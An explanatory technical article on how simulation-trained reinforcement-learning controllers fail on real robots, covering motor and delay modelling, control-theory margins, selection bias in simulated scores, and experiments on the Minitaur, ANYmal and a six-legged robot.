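# Documented failures of simulation-trained controllers on physical hardware

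## How a controller trained in simulation can go wrong on hardware

A controller is the rule that turns a machine's measurements into commands. It may set the next position of a robot's knee or the temperature of the water leaving a building's chiller. Engineers call the controlled machine the plant. Many recent controllers are neural networks, often trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The RL literature calls such a controller a policy.

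Most of a controller's trial and error takes place in a simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) points out that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would mean months of continuous running on hardware, with wear and falls throughout. Engineers then run the trained network on the real machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. This often works. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), walking controllers trained entirely in simulation now transfer routinely, while grasping and handling objects remains harder. When transfer fails, the fault can be in the simulator, the motor, or anything between them.

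### From the simulator to the motor

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from simulation to hardware for one controller of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the simulator, the network receives the robot's body velocity and orientation, its joint angles and velocities, the commanded speed and the network's own previous output 50 times a second. It returns a target offset for each of the twelve joints. The simulator then advances the physics and computes a reward for matching the commanded speed, with penalties for faults such as slipping feet. The training algorithm adjusts the network, and the cycle repeats across many simulated robots at once.

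The simulated physics is approximate. Most simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid, reduce contact to simplified points and friction laws, and advance time in discrete steps. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward in simulation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that a controller can score very well by exploiting modelling errors that don't carry over to any real machine.

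After training, engineers export the network to a file, often in the ONNX format, and a program on the robot runs it. The joint order, input scaling and control rate must match those used in training. For example, on a Unitree R1 humanoid, *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) stores the input scaling inside the ONNX file, runs the network at 50 Hz and streams motor commands at 500 Hz.

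Errors in exporting a controller can be hard to detect. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid of about 35 kg to perform a Japanese festival dance. The exported file also contained settings for the robot, including the stiffness and damping of its joints, and the training software silently wrote these settings incorrectly. The controller performed excellently in simulation. On hardware, the robot trembled, veered and fell, with no error message, and each new export produced a different instability. Shehata attributes the problem to random variation of the simulator's parameters during training, which carried over into the file, but describes the mechanism only in general terms, so another team would find it hard to check.

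Sensors can also cause problems. In training, the network usually receives the simulated robot's true state, but on hardware it receives estimates, which Bao and colleagues describe as subject to drifting bias, delay and occasional dropouts. *Mind the Phase* (2026) gets Spot's body velocity from odometry, an estimate of the robot's own motion. Cheaper robots measure much less. The servos in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) report joint velocity as roughly zero, so only 15 of one network's 60 inputs come from real sensors. Software sets the body velocity input to 0.7 times the commanded value.

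The type of sensor error matters as well as its size. Simulators commonly add new random jitter at every step, whereas a real position estimate drifts and stays offset. One version of Shehata's controller, trained with jitter alone, followed its position estimate as it drifted and completed the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying the robot. The next version, trained with simulated drift, danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling. Shehata intended to change only one thing between versions but did not match the floor, operator or session, so the trial is better evidence that training with drift helps than of how much it helps.

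The network's output rarely goes straight to the motor. A faster loop, the PD controller, converts each target angle into a torque:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q the measured joint angle and q̇ its velocity. The gains K_p and K_d set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists motion. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) explains that the network and this loop form a single system, because the network learned with the loop in place. If the gains change, the same network output produces a different torque. *ZEST* (2026), on athletic robot motion, therefore keeps the gains identical in simulation and on hardware. Matching the gains does not remove every difference between the two, because manufacturers' firmware often contains filters and rate limits that users cannot inspect and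 general simulators leave out.

Last is the actuator, the part that carries out the command. Many simulators deliver the requested torque instantly and in full. Bao and colleagues give the equations for a real electric motor:

di/dt = (v − R i − k_e ω) / L, with τ = k_t i

The voltage v drives a current i through a coil with resistance R and inductance L, and torque is proportional to current. Inductance makes the current build up gradually, so torque lags the command. A motor turning at speed ω also generates an opposing voltage k_e ω, leaving less voltage to drive current, so the available torque falls as speed rises. A motor at its limit is saturated, and a larger command has no further effect. Gears add play between their teeth and friction that holds a joint still until the force is large enough. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists both among the effects missing from simulations of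 a robot hand.

The first controllers that Miller and colleagues ran on Spot showed several of these effects: less torque than expected, slow leg swings and joints that overshot. The team added a 5-millisecond delay to the simulator to match measured communication times, and fitted joint friction and torque limits to recorded runs. A controller retrained on this model reached 5.2 metres per second, compared with 3.7 for one trained without it. The team also changed the reward slightly, so the better model may not explain the whole gain. The legs still swung too slowly because the simulator lacked the robot's limits on electrical power. Other teams replace the idealised motor in the simulator with an actuator network, a neural network fitted to real motor data.

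### Reality gap and performance gap

Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and the real system the reality gap, a problem they had already studied by 1995, in an experiment on simulator noise with small wheeled robots. Aljalbout and colleagues define its two main components as follows:

G_dyn = E_real [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E_real [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

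T gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and O the probability of each sensor reading in state s. D is any measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and E_real averages over the situations that arise in the real system. The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to one particular controller π:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J is the total reward the controller can expect, with later rewards counting for less.

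The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because D includes every difference, while J reflects only those that change the reward. Wrong wall colours don't affect a controller that has no camera, and feedback can correct for a joint with somewhat more friction than the simulator had. The survey also cites experiments in which tuning a simulator's parameters for good control worked better than using the most likely physical values.

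A small error can tip a balancing robot into a state that was not in its training, where its next command is worse. For controllers trained to imitate an expert, *Physical AI* cites a bound under which the extra loss over T steps can grow as T²ε, where ε is the probability of an error per step in the states the expert visits.

A controller that fails equally in simulation and on hardware has a performance gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove that a controller is good. A higher simulated score also doesn't guarantee better hardware results. Shehata's drift-trained version scored 35.4 in simulation, compared with its predecessor's 40.3, but did better on the robot.

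Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into four families. The table gives one example of each.

| Family | Something simulators often leave out | Symptom on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Battery voltage that drops under load | Joints deliver less torque than the motion needs |
| Perception | Sensor noise that persists over time and varies with conditions | A controller trained on simple random noise fails |
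| Actuation | Lag and dead zones in motors | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement, especially at speed |
| System design | Late or lost messages between components | Freezing, slowing or jerky fallback motion |

*Physical AI* classifies the causes of failure differently and adds two that an accurate physics model would not fix. Training may omit objects or starting positions that the robot encounters in use, which is a case of distribution shift. The simulator may also count a result as a success when it would fail in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that would not hold in its fixture.

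### System identification and domain randomization

System identification means measuring the real plant in order to set the simulator's parameters. In the form given by Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, the engineer looks for the parameters e that minimise

Σ | x_real(t+1) − f_sim(x_real(t), u(t), e) |²

where x is the state, u the command and f_sim the simulator's prediction one step ahead. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) shows a typical procedure: drive each joint of a real arm and hand with sinusoidal commands, replay the same commands in simulation, and adjust stiffness and damping until the two motions agree. The method can correct a wrong value but cannot supply a missing effect, and the data may not settle which value is wrong. A block that resists a push may be heavy, or the table may be rough. It also needs usable recordings. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real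 Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a Digit humanoid fell whenever it had to walk backwards. The team therefore had no valid recording of backward walking, could not reproduce the fall in simulation, and ended up with retrained controllers that failed in the same way.

Domain randomization trains the controller to tolerate the uncertainty without reducing it. During training, the engineer draws new simulator parameters e from a distribution p(e) and maximizes the average score, E_{e∼p(e)}[J_sim(π; e)]. An early example, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong, Ray and colleagues, 2017), varied textures, lights and camera positions so that a network trained on artificial images could locate real objects. Engineers now also vary masses, friction, delays and motor strength. A range that is too narrow may exclude the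 real machine, while one that is too wide tends to produce a cautious controller or one that never learns the task. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator first and randomize around the result, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, whose mass and length were hidden, stood in for reality. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. A controller trained on the initial guess scored −771. Ten measurement runs raised this to −344, while randomizing over a wide range that included the true values gave only −749. The test favoured measurement because the fitted equations were exactly right and only two numbers were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to matter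 more where the simulator omits friction, delay or contact effects, as it does for most real machines.

Both methods make the term "zero-shot transfer" harder to interpret. It means running the controller on hardware without further training there, but *Physical AI* notes that real data may still have been used to fit the simulator or choose which trained version to use.

### What can happen, and what can show it

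The mildest outcome is a lower success rate. The first version of Shehata's dance controller reached the time limit in 98% of simulated episodes, but the physical robot fell after roughly ten seconds. These results are only loosely comparable, because a simulated episode lasted 10 seconds and the dance lasted 43.

A controller can also do worse than the conventional baseline, which in a building is usually a rule-based controller with fixed schedules and thresholds. Losing performance in transfer doesn't always put a controller below that baseline. The Spot controller trained without the fitted motor model degraded badly on hardware, but it still ran at 3.7 metres per second, more than twice the 1.6 metres per second of the manufacturer's default controller.

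A robot arm may shake (oscillation), or a motor may sit at its limit (saturation), even while the task succeeds. Latency, the time between a measurement and the resulting command taking effect, can cause the shaking. The controllers in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produced smooth motion with a total latency of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds for the network's computation. When the researchers raised the computation time to 60 milliseconds, the motion became jittery and performance dropped substantially.

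Abrupt failure is a sudden loss of function, often after a modest change in conditions. A later version of the dancing robot completed its 46-second routine on a hard floor but fell on a foam mat.

Different kinds of evidence about these outcomes support different conclusions. A theorem proves what must happen in any system that meets its assumptions, but not that a given robot meets them. An ablation changes one component and holds the rest fixed, so it can identify a cause. For example, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (2026) compares how a real leg and three simulated versions with the same motor settings and delay respond to one joint command, which isolates the effect of how each version models the leg. Comparing simulated and real scores measures the performance gap but doesn't explain it.

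A side-by-side trial can show whether the learned controller beats the conventional one on a given plant, if weather, load or wear did not favour either. Field deployments test a controller in conditions nobody selected, but usually without a matched comparison. An incident report can establish that a failure happened, and sometimes how, but it does not give a failure rate unless someone also counted the runs without failures. Literature reviews can show how often researchers report a problem, which depends on what they chose to measure and publish.

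## What control theory predicts about delay, saturation and model error

Control theory, the mathematics of feedback loops, gives exact answers for simple machines. One of the simplest is a mass of 1 kg on a frictionless rail, which a motor pushes towards a target position. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the plant obeys ẍ = u, where x is the distance from the target and u is the force. Engineers write this plant as 1/s², with s standing for one differentiation with respect to time. For this plant, the PD formula from the previous section becomes

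u = −K_p x − K_d ẋ

A soft version of this controller has K_p = 100 and K_d = 20, and a stiff version has K_p = 2500 and K_d = 100. Without delay, combining the two equations gives ẍ + K_d ẋ + K_p x = 0, whose characteristic equation is (s + 10)² = 0 for the soft controller and (s + 50)² = 0 for the stiff one. Both return a displaced mass to its target without overshooting, but the stiff one does it five times as fast, so it is the better controller in a simulator that has no delay.

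Near any one posture, small changes in a neural network's inputs usually produce roughly proportional changes in its output. The constants of proportionality act as K_p and K_d, though they can differ between postures. The example is therefore also a rough guide to learned controllers, as long as the motion stays small.

### How much delay a loop tolerates

Now let the controller act on measurements that are h seconds old. Imagine a small sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second, travelling round the loop. On each trip the controller and plant together multiply its size by

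|L| = √(K_p² + K_d² ω²) / ω²

The plant delays the wave by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, and the controller's velocity term advances it by arctan(K_d ω / K_p). The controller pushes against the motion it measures, so if the wave returns half a cycle late, the push reinforces the motion instead of opposing it. If the wave also returns at full amplitude, the oscillation sustains itself.

The frequency at which |L| = 1 is the crossover frequency, ω_c. Solving for it gives

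ω_c² = (K_d² + √(K_d⁴ + 4K_p²)) / 2

The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the crossover frequency ω_c before it becomes unstable, and here it equals arctan(K_d ω_c / K_p). A pure delay h adds a lag of ω_c h at that frequency without changing the signal's amplitude. The largest tolerable delay, or delay margin, is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by ω_c. The online textbook chapter *Delay and delay margin* derives this formula.

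| | Soft (K_p = 100, K_d = 20) | Stiff (K_p = 2500, K_d = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover frequency | 20.6 rad/s | 102.9 rad/s |
| Phase margin | 76.3° | 76.3° |
| Delay margin | 64.7 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Lag added by a 20 ms delay | 23.6° | 117.9° |
| Phase margin left | 52.8° | −41.6° |

The two loops have the same phase margin, but the stiff one reacts five times as fast, so the same delay uses up five times as much of that margin. A delay of 20 milliseconds is realistic. Sandha, Garcia and colleagues measured 15 to 34 milliseconds for the network's computation alone on a small model car in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*. With a 20-millisecond delay, the soft loop remains stable, but the delayed equation for the stiff loop gives an oscillation of about 12 Hz that doubles in size roughly every 40 milliseconds. At that rate, an error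 of a tenth of a millimetre would reach ten centimetres in about 0.4 seconds if the motor could supply the force.

Raising the gain can reduce the delay margin by moving the crossover to a higher frequency and by shrinking the phase margin. In a worked exercise from *Delay and delay margin*, a tenfold increase in gain cuts the delay margin from 3.49 to 0.296 seconds.

The same rule applies to slow plants, on a longer timescale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, Wafi (2026) used RL to train a neural controller on a simulated process with a time constant of about 156 seconds and no delay. Wafi then ran the controller, without retraining it, with delays of 5 to 300 seconds and a valve that tended to stick. It worked at delays below about 20 seconds and did worse at longer ones. Conventional controllers also deteriorated, and their responses diverged at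 300 seconds, so learned controllers are not the only ones sensitive to delay. On a plant that is unstable without control, the same network tracked its target less well at a delay of 10 seconds than it had on the stable plant.

The Smith predictor, introduced in 1957 to compensate for delay, runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects the measurement by the difference between the model's undelayed and delayed outputs. If the model is exact, the delay no longer affects stability, although the plant still responds late. In Wafi's simulations, the predictor greatly reduced the effect of delay. But any error in the model's dynamics or assumed delay feeds back into the loop and can destabilise it.

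Theory can also prove some neural controllers stable. Wafi proves a condition under which a simpler loop, without the predictor, remains stable at every constant delay. The network's output must change slowly enough with its input, and the plant must be stable without control, which rules out a balancing robot.

### What saturation does to the oscillation

No real motor can supply an ever-growing force. Suppose the motor in the stiff loop delivers the commanded force up to a limit F, and F for any larger command. A sinusoidal command with amplitude A greater than F then produces a sine wave of force with its peaks cut off at ±F.

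The describing function is a way of estimating what happens next. It keeps only the part of the clipped wave at the original frequency and treats the motor as an amplifier whose gain depends on the size of the command. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) derives this gain as

N(A) = (2/π) [ arcsin(F/A) + (F/A) √(1 − (F/A)²) ]

for A greater than F, and N = 1 for smaller commands. The more the controller asks for beyond the limit, the smaller the fraction it gets. A steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, needs N·L = −1: the wave must come back at the same size and exactly half a cycle late.

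The timing condition fixes the frequency. With the stiff gains and a 20-millisecond delay it reads

arctan(0.04 ω) = 0.02 ω

and the solution is ω = 58.3 radians per second, or 9.3 Hz. At that frequency |L| = 1.87, so N must be 1/1.87 = 0.536. The formula for N then gives A ≈ 2.3F, which means that the controller's commands peak at 2.3 times what the motor can deliver. The motor spends about 70% of each cycle at its limit. With a limit of 10 newtons, the mass swings about 4 millimetres to either side of its target.

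This oscillation is stable in the sense that the loop returns to it after a disturbance. If the swing shrinks, the motor delivers a larger share of each command, the loop gain rises above one and the swing grows again. If the swing grows too large, the share falls and the swing shrinks. An engineer would therefore see a steady tremor rather than runaway growth, and a larger motor would increase the tremor's amplitude without changing its frequency.

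The 9.3 Hz figure is an estimate, because the describing-function method ignores the higher frequencies in the clipped wave. Taylor (1999), in *Describing Functions*, explains that the method works best when the plant filters those frequencies out, and is least reliable when a loop only just meets or misses the condition for oscillating. In Taylor's example of a missile's roll control, the method predicts 24.4 radians per second and a detailed simulation gives 23.1. The stiff loop weakens the third harmonic only about threefold relative to the main wave, so some error is likely here too. For a motor that could only switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, the exact frequency is 8.3 Hz, while the method again gives 9.3 Hz. The saturated loop's true frequency should lie between the two, at roughly 9 Hz.

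The delay started this oscillation, and saturation at the force limit only stopped its growth. In the MIT example, which uses a different plant, lowering the gain far enough removes the limit cycle even though the actuator still saturates.

Saturation alone can cause failure in a machine that falls over without control. Suppose gravity pushes the machine further from balance in proportion to how far it leans, so that ẍ = a²x + u, and the motor's push u cannot exceed U. The combination z = x + ẋ/a then obeys ż = a z + u/a. Once z exceeds U/a², it keeps growing whatever the controller commands. With a = 3 per second and a maximum push of 1 metre per second squared, a machine at rest cannot recover from a lean of more than 11 centimetres. If the simulated motor is stronger than the real one, training can produce a controller that relies on recoveries the hardware cannot make.

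### Why training makes matters worse

An engineer comparing the two PD controllers in a simulator without delay would pick the stiff one. RL chooses among a vast number of possible networks in the same way, and its score doesn't reward keeping a margin for effects that the simulator leaves out.

The controller with the best score in a model can be extremely fragile. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reviews a well-known example by the control theorist John Doyle. It uses linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which calculates the optimal controller for a linear plant with noisy measurements. Doyle's optimal controller has a phase margin of 0.07 degrees, compared with 76 degrees for the PD loops above. The loop becomes unstable if the real gain is 0.07% higher or 2% lower than the model's. Doyle chose this plant to show that optimality does not guarantee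 robustness, so the example is not evidence that most optimal controllers are this fragile. The related LQR method does guarantee good margins, but it needs the plant's true state, which is not available on hardware.

Choosing the best scorer also makes its simulated score too high on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They consider training on n simulators whose parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, are random draws from one distribution. Write J(θ, ξ) for the score of controller θ in simulator ξ, and Ĵ_n(θ) for its average over the n simulators. The bias is

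b = E[ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

In any set of simulators, the winning controller scores at least as well as the truly best one. The truly best controller's score is correct when averaged over all possible sets, so the winner's average score must be at least that high.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose controller A would score 100 on the real machine and controller B would score 95. The simulator's score for each is either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability and independently, so its scores are correct on average.

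| Simulated score of A | Simulated score of B | Probability | Winner | Winner's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 85 or 105 | 1/2 | A | 100 |
| 90 | 105 | 1/4 | B | 95 |
| 90 | 85 | 1/4 | A | 100 |

The winner averages 103.75 in simulation and 98.75 in reality. Of the 5-point difference, 3.75 points are the simulation optimisation bias, and the other 1.25 come from sometimes choosing the worse controller. The bias grows with the number of controllers compared. With ten controllers that would all score 100 in reality, the winner averages 109.98 in simulation, because it scores below 110 only if the simulator underrates all ten. Selective publication of results can produce a similar bias.

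Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias cannot increase, on average, as the number of simulators rises, and they use this result in their training method. The method trains a candidate controller on one set of simulators and several reference controllers on other sets, then measures how far the candidate falls short of each reference on that reference's own simulators. It restarts training with more simulators until a statistical upper limit on the shortfall is small enough.

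The guarantee depends on the real machine resembling some draw from the distribution, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this. If every simulator lacks the delay, training on a thousand of them will favour the stiff controller as strongly as training on one. Adding simulators reduces the error from too few draws, but it doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

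### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

The PD controllers above follow the same formula however far the mass is from its target, whereas a neural network's commands can get worse outside the states it was trained on.

A toy calculation shows what follows. Suppose that at each step the controller removes a tenth of the position error x, while a mismatch between simulator and machine adds a fixed amount ε:

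x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + ε

Suppose the controller removes a tenth of the error at each step and model mismatch adds ε, so that the error settles at 10ε. Suppose also that training covered errors only up to 10 millimetres, and that beyond this the network's commands make the error grow by a tenth per step. With ε = 0.9 millimetres, the error settles at 9 millimetres and the machine runs indefinitely. With ε = 1.1 millimetres, an error that starts at zero passes 10 millimetres at step 23 and 100 millimetres 18 steps later, which takes less than a second in all at 50 steps a second. A test on the machine with the smaller mismatch would have given little warning of this failure.

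A timing mismatch can have a similar effect. Sandha and colleagues point out that if delays vary on the robot but not in the simulator, the same command in the same state leads to different next states, so the controller operates on a distribution it was not trained on.

The most precise results on how fast such errors grow concern controllers that imitate an expert's recorded demonstrations. In older theory, including the T²ε bound from the previous section, the total error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that those results rely on matching the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for a motor command that can take any value. They construct control problems with a stable plant and a smooth, predictable expert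 in which the error in use still exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof uses two plants that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each has its own expert, whose commands stabilise that plant but would destabilise the other. Sending no commands would be safe on both plants, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, predictable controller that copies the demonstrations well must destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a plant, sending no commands, or random ones, gave larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end.

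The theorem applies only to controllers that learn solely from a fixed set of demonstrations, without knowing the plant's dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple imitation works when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the expert's commands stabilise the plant. Their simulations suggest that action chunking, which means committing to several commands at a time, reduces the growth of errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. When the plant itself is unstable, though, demonstrations confined to the expert's usual path may not be enough for any learning method.

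RL in a simulator avoids part of this problem because the controller makes its own mistakes during training and learns to recover from them. It still has no experience of states that only the real machine reaches, such as those caused by an unmodelled delay. The exponential result therefore doesn't apply directly to simulator-trained controllers, but the toy calculation applies wherever the network's commands get worse outside the training range.

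### What theory cannot settle

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* gives an encouraging result. It treats the real machine as one unknown member of a family of simulators. If the family is finite or varies smoothly, the best controller for the whole family loses only o(H) over H steps compared with the best controller for the real machine, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The result assumes that training finds the best controller for the family and that the family includes the real machine, so it does not cover effects missing from every simulator.

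General guarantees for learned controllers are scarce. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) finds that most RL methods designed for delay have no proof of stability, and describes combining such proofs with learning as a largely unresolved problem. Engineers can instead measure margins, and *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment that estimates a controller's delay margin from data without a model of the plant.

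A stability margin shows how much error a loop can take, but not which error a given machine has. Several of the causes that Aljalbout and colleagues list can produce the same symptom. Suppose the stiff loop runs with a delay of 10 milliseconds, which it tolerates. Any one of these changes is then enough to make it oscillate:

- another 3 milliseconds of delay
- a motor whose force lags the command with a time constant of 5 milliseconds
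- a mass 30% lighter than the simulated one, which responds more strongly to each command

The three cases oscillate at about 16, 14 and 22 Hz at the edge of instability. An engineer could in principle identify the cause from the frequency, but would need to know every other property of the machine accurately, and motor saturation would shift the frequencies again.

Muratore and colleagues tested simulation-trained controllers on two laboratory machines, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Controllers trained with randomized parameters succeeded in most cases. This is good evidence that randomization helped, but many parameters varied together, so the comparison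 does not show which one mattered.

Muratore and colleagues could only suggest causes: a wrong friction value for the ball balancer, and heavy wear on the cart's plastic gear, which the simulator left out. They proposed testing the friction explanation by training several controllers on simulators that differed only in friction and, if those also failed, varying the next parameter. They did not run this test, which they expected to become prohibitively slow.

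## Controlled experiments on motor models in walking robots

Experiments on walking robots have come closer to changing one simulator setting at a time than those of Muratore and colleagues. In most of them, engineers train some controllers with a simple model of the robot's motors and others with a better model, then run both sets on the same robot.

The simple model is usually an ideal torque source, which delivers any commanded torque instantly. A real leg actuator has friction and produces less torque at higher speeds. It also has limited bandwidth, so it follows slow commands well but responds late and weakly to fast ones. Its gears and springs flex, so the motor can turn before the leg does.

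Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe how such effects combine in ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg with a spring in each of its 12 joints. A PD loop turns the target angle into a desired torque, a second loop turns the torque into a desired current, and a third sets the motor's voltages. The motor turns a high-ratio gear, which deflects the spring that moves the leg. The joint's response time varies with the size of the command, so a fixed delay cannot describe it.

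### The Minitaur: torque curve and latency

The Minitaur, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, is a simpler case because its eight motors drive the legs directly, without gears. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained controllers for it in the Bullet physics engine. Bullet's built-in position control calculated the torque that would satisfy the PD formula at the end of each time step, whereas a real PD loop can use only the angle and velocity it has already measured. With high gains, a motor could therefore be stable in simulation but oscillate in reality.

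The team replaced Bullet's method with an ordinary PD loop and the motor equation from the first section, leaving out the inductance. Even with this change, controllers that worked in simulation often left the real robot sinking to its feet or unable to lift them. The equation makes torque proportional to current, but a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced the linear relation with a piecewise-linear curve.

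They also measured latency by sending the motor a voltage spike lasting one time step and timing how long the sensors took to report a movement. The PD loop, which ran on a small chip near the motors, had a latency of 3 milliseconds. The neural network ran on a separate computer, and its latency was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. The improved simulator stored past sensor readings and fed them to the network with a matching delay.

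Controllers trained in the original simulator learned a slow walk, but the real robot fell immediately when it used them. Those trained in the improved simulator learned to gallop, reaching 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the real robot. The learned gallop was about as fast as the one experts had designed by hand, but used 35% less mechanical power.

Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting controllers under each of three conditions. They took the three with the highest simulated scores from each condition and ran each one three times on the robot. The controllers trained in the original simulator performed poorly on the robot, whether or not training had included random pushes. Those trained in the improved simulator with random pushes scored about the same on the robot as in simulation.

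Because the pushes stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the simulator improvements, but it can't separate the motor model from the latency, since both changed together. The team adds that controllers failed on the robot if either was missing, but gives no figures. The evidence for the bent torque curve is an observation during development rather than a counted trial.

Selecting the top three of 100 controllers also favours those that exploit simulator errors, as expected from simulation optimisation bias. A worse simulator has more errors to exploit, so the difference between typical controllers may be smaller than between the selected ones. The test is still realistic, because engineers do choose controllers by simulated score.

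Even with a good motor model in the improved simulator, some trotting controllers failed on the robot until the team removed the eight motor angles from the network's inputs, leaving only the body's tilt and rotation. Networks with the motor angles scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. With the smaller set of inputs and randomization during training, all nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall.

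### ANYmal: a motor model learned from data

ANYmal's geared, springy joints are much harder to describe with equations. Hwangbo and colleagues note that an earlier model of the same kind of joint had nearly 100 parameters. They instead trained an actuator network to predict joint torque. Its inputs are the current values of the joint's velocity and position error (target angle minus actual angle), along with their values 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The earlier values let the network infer what the sensors cannot measure, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring.

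To collect data, the team moved the robot's feet in sine waves of 5 to 10 centimetres at 1 to 25 Hz, while a person pushed the robot around. The 12 identical joints produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. A network trained on too narrow a range of frequencies caused unnatural oscillations in simulation.

The table gives the average torque error in newton metres, for joints that can deliver up to 40.

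| Test data | Actuator network | Ideal motor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the sine-wave recordings | 0.740 | 3.55 |
| Recordings of the robot walking under trained controllers | 0.966 | 5.74 |

The network's error was about 30% higher on real walking than on data like its training data, a mild case of distribution shift, but it was still only about a sixth of the ideal motor model's error.

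The team then trained walking controllers by the same procedure with three motor models: the actuator network, an ideal motor and an analytic model. The analytic model contained the joint's control code and measured physical parameters, and the team had spent more than a week tuning its delays and friction by hand. On the robot, the controllers trained with the ideal and analytic models fell before completing one step, their limbs shaking violently. The one trained with the actuator network ran for five minutes without failing. Its average error in forward speed was 2.2%, about one percentage point more than in simulation. A second controller reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, which was 25% above ANYmal's previous record.

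Only the motor model changed, so it almost certainly caused the falls. It is less clear which part of the model was at fault. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect the delays, and the shaking resembles the behavior predicted in the delay-margin example, but the comparison did not test this by adding a delay to an ideal motor. This version of the analytic model was inadequate, but a better-tuned one might have worked.

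The controllers also tolerated an imperfect model. They kept working after the team added about 2 kg of equipment and fitted one drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. Controllers with different activation functions, the formulas that shape each artificial neuron's output, could score alike in simulation but behave very differently on the robot. The team attributes this to some of these functions having no upper limit, so an unfamiliar state can produce a very large command.

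### Static friction in a six-legged robot

An actuator network can learn only from the motions in its data. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the Saturn Lite, a waterproof, 32 kg six-legged robot from Lenovo. The team first trained a controller with the usual randomization of joint inertia, damping, motor strength and control gains. The robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.

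The team recorded the backward walking, trained an actuator network on it, and used the network to train a new controller. The robot could now walk forwards on flat ground, though unsteadily, but it could not climb stairs. Hu and colleagues blame the data, which contained only backward walking on flat ground.

They then measured the joints and found that the shin motor had about nine times as much static friction as the one in the Unitree Go1, a common four-legged robot. The friction was 0.98% of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.13% for the Go1. Removing the waterproof seals cut the friction by 70%.

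When the simulator included the measured friction, training failed and the simulated robot learned to stand still. Early in training a network's commands are nearly random, and friction keeps most of them from moving the robot. Introducing friction gradually produced a controller that shook badly on the real robot. Varying the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value worked, presumably because some of the simulated robots had almost no friction and were easy to move.

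The team also tried the controllers in Webots, a different simulator:

| Training method | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual randomization | Best of the three | Walked backwards, fell going forwards |
| Actuator network | Behaved abnormally, then failed | Walked forwards unsteadily, failed on stairs |
| Randomization including static friction | Jittered and jumped, but managed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

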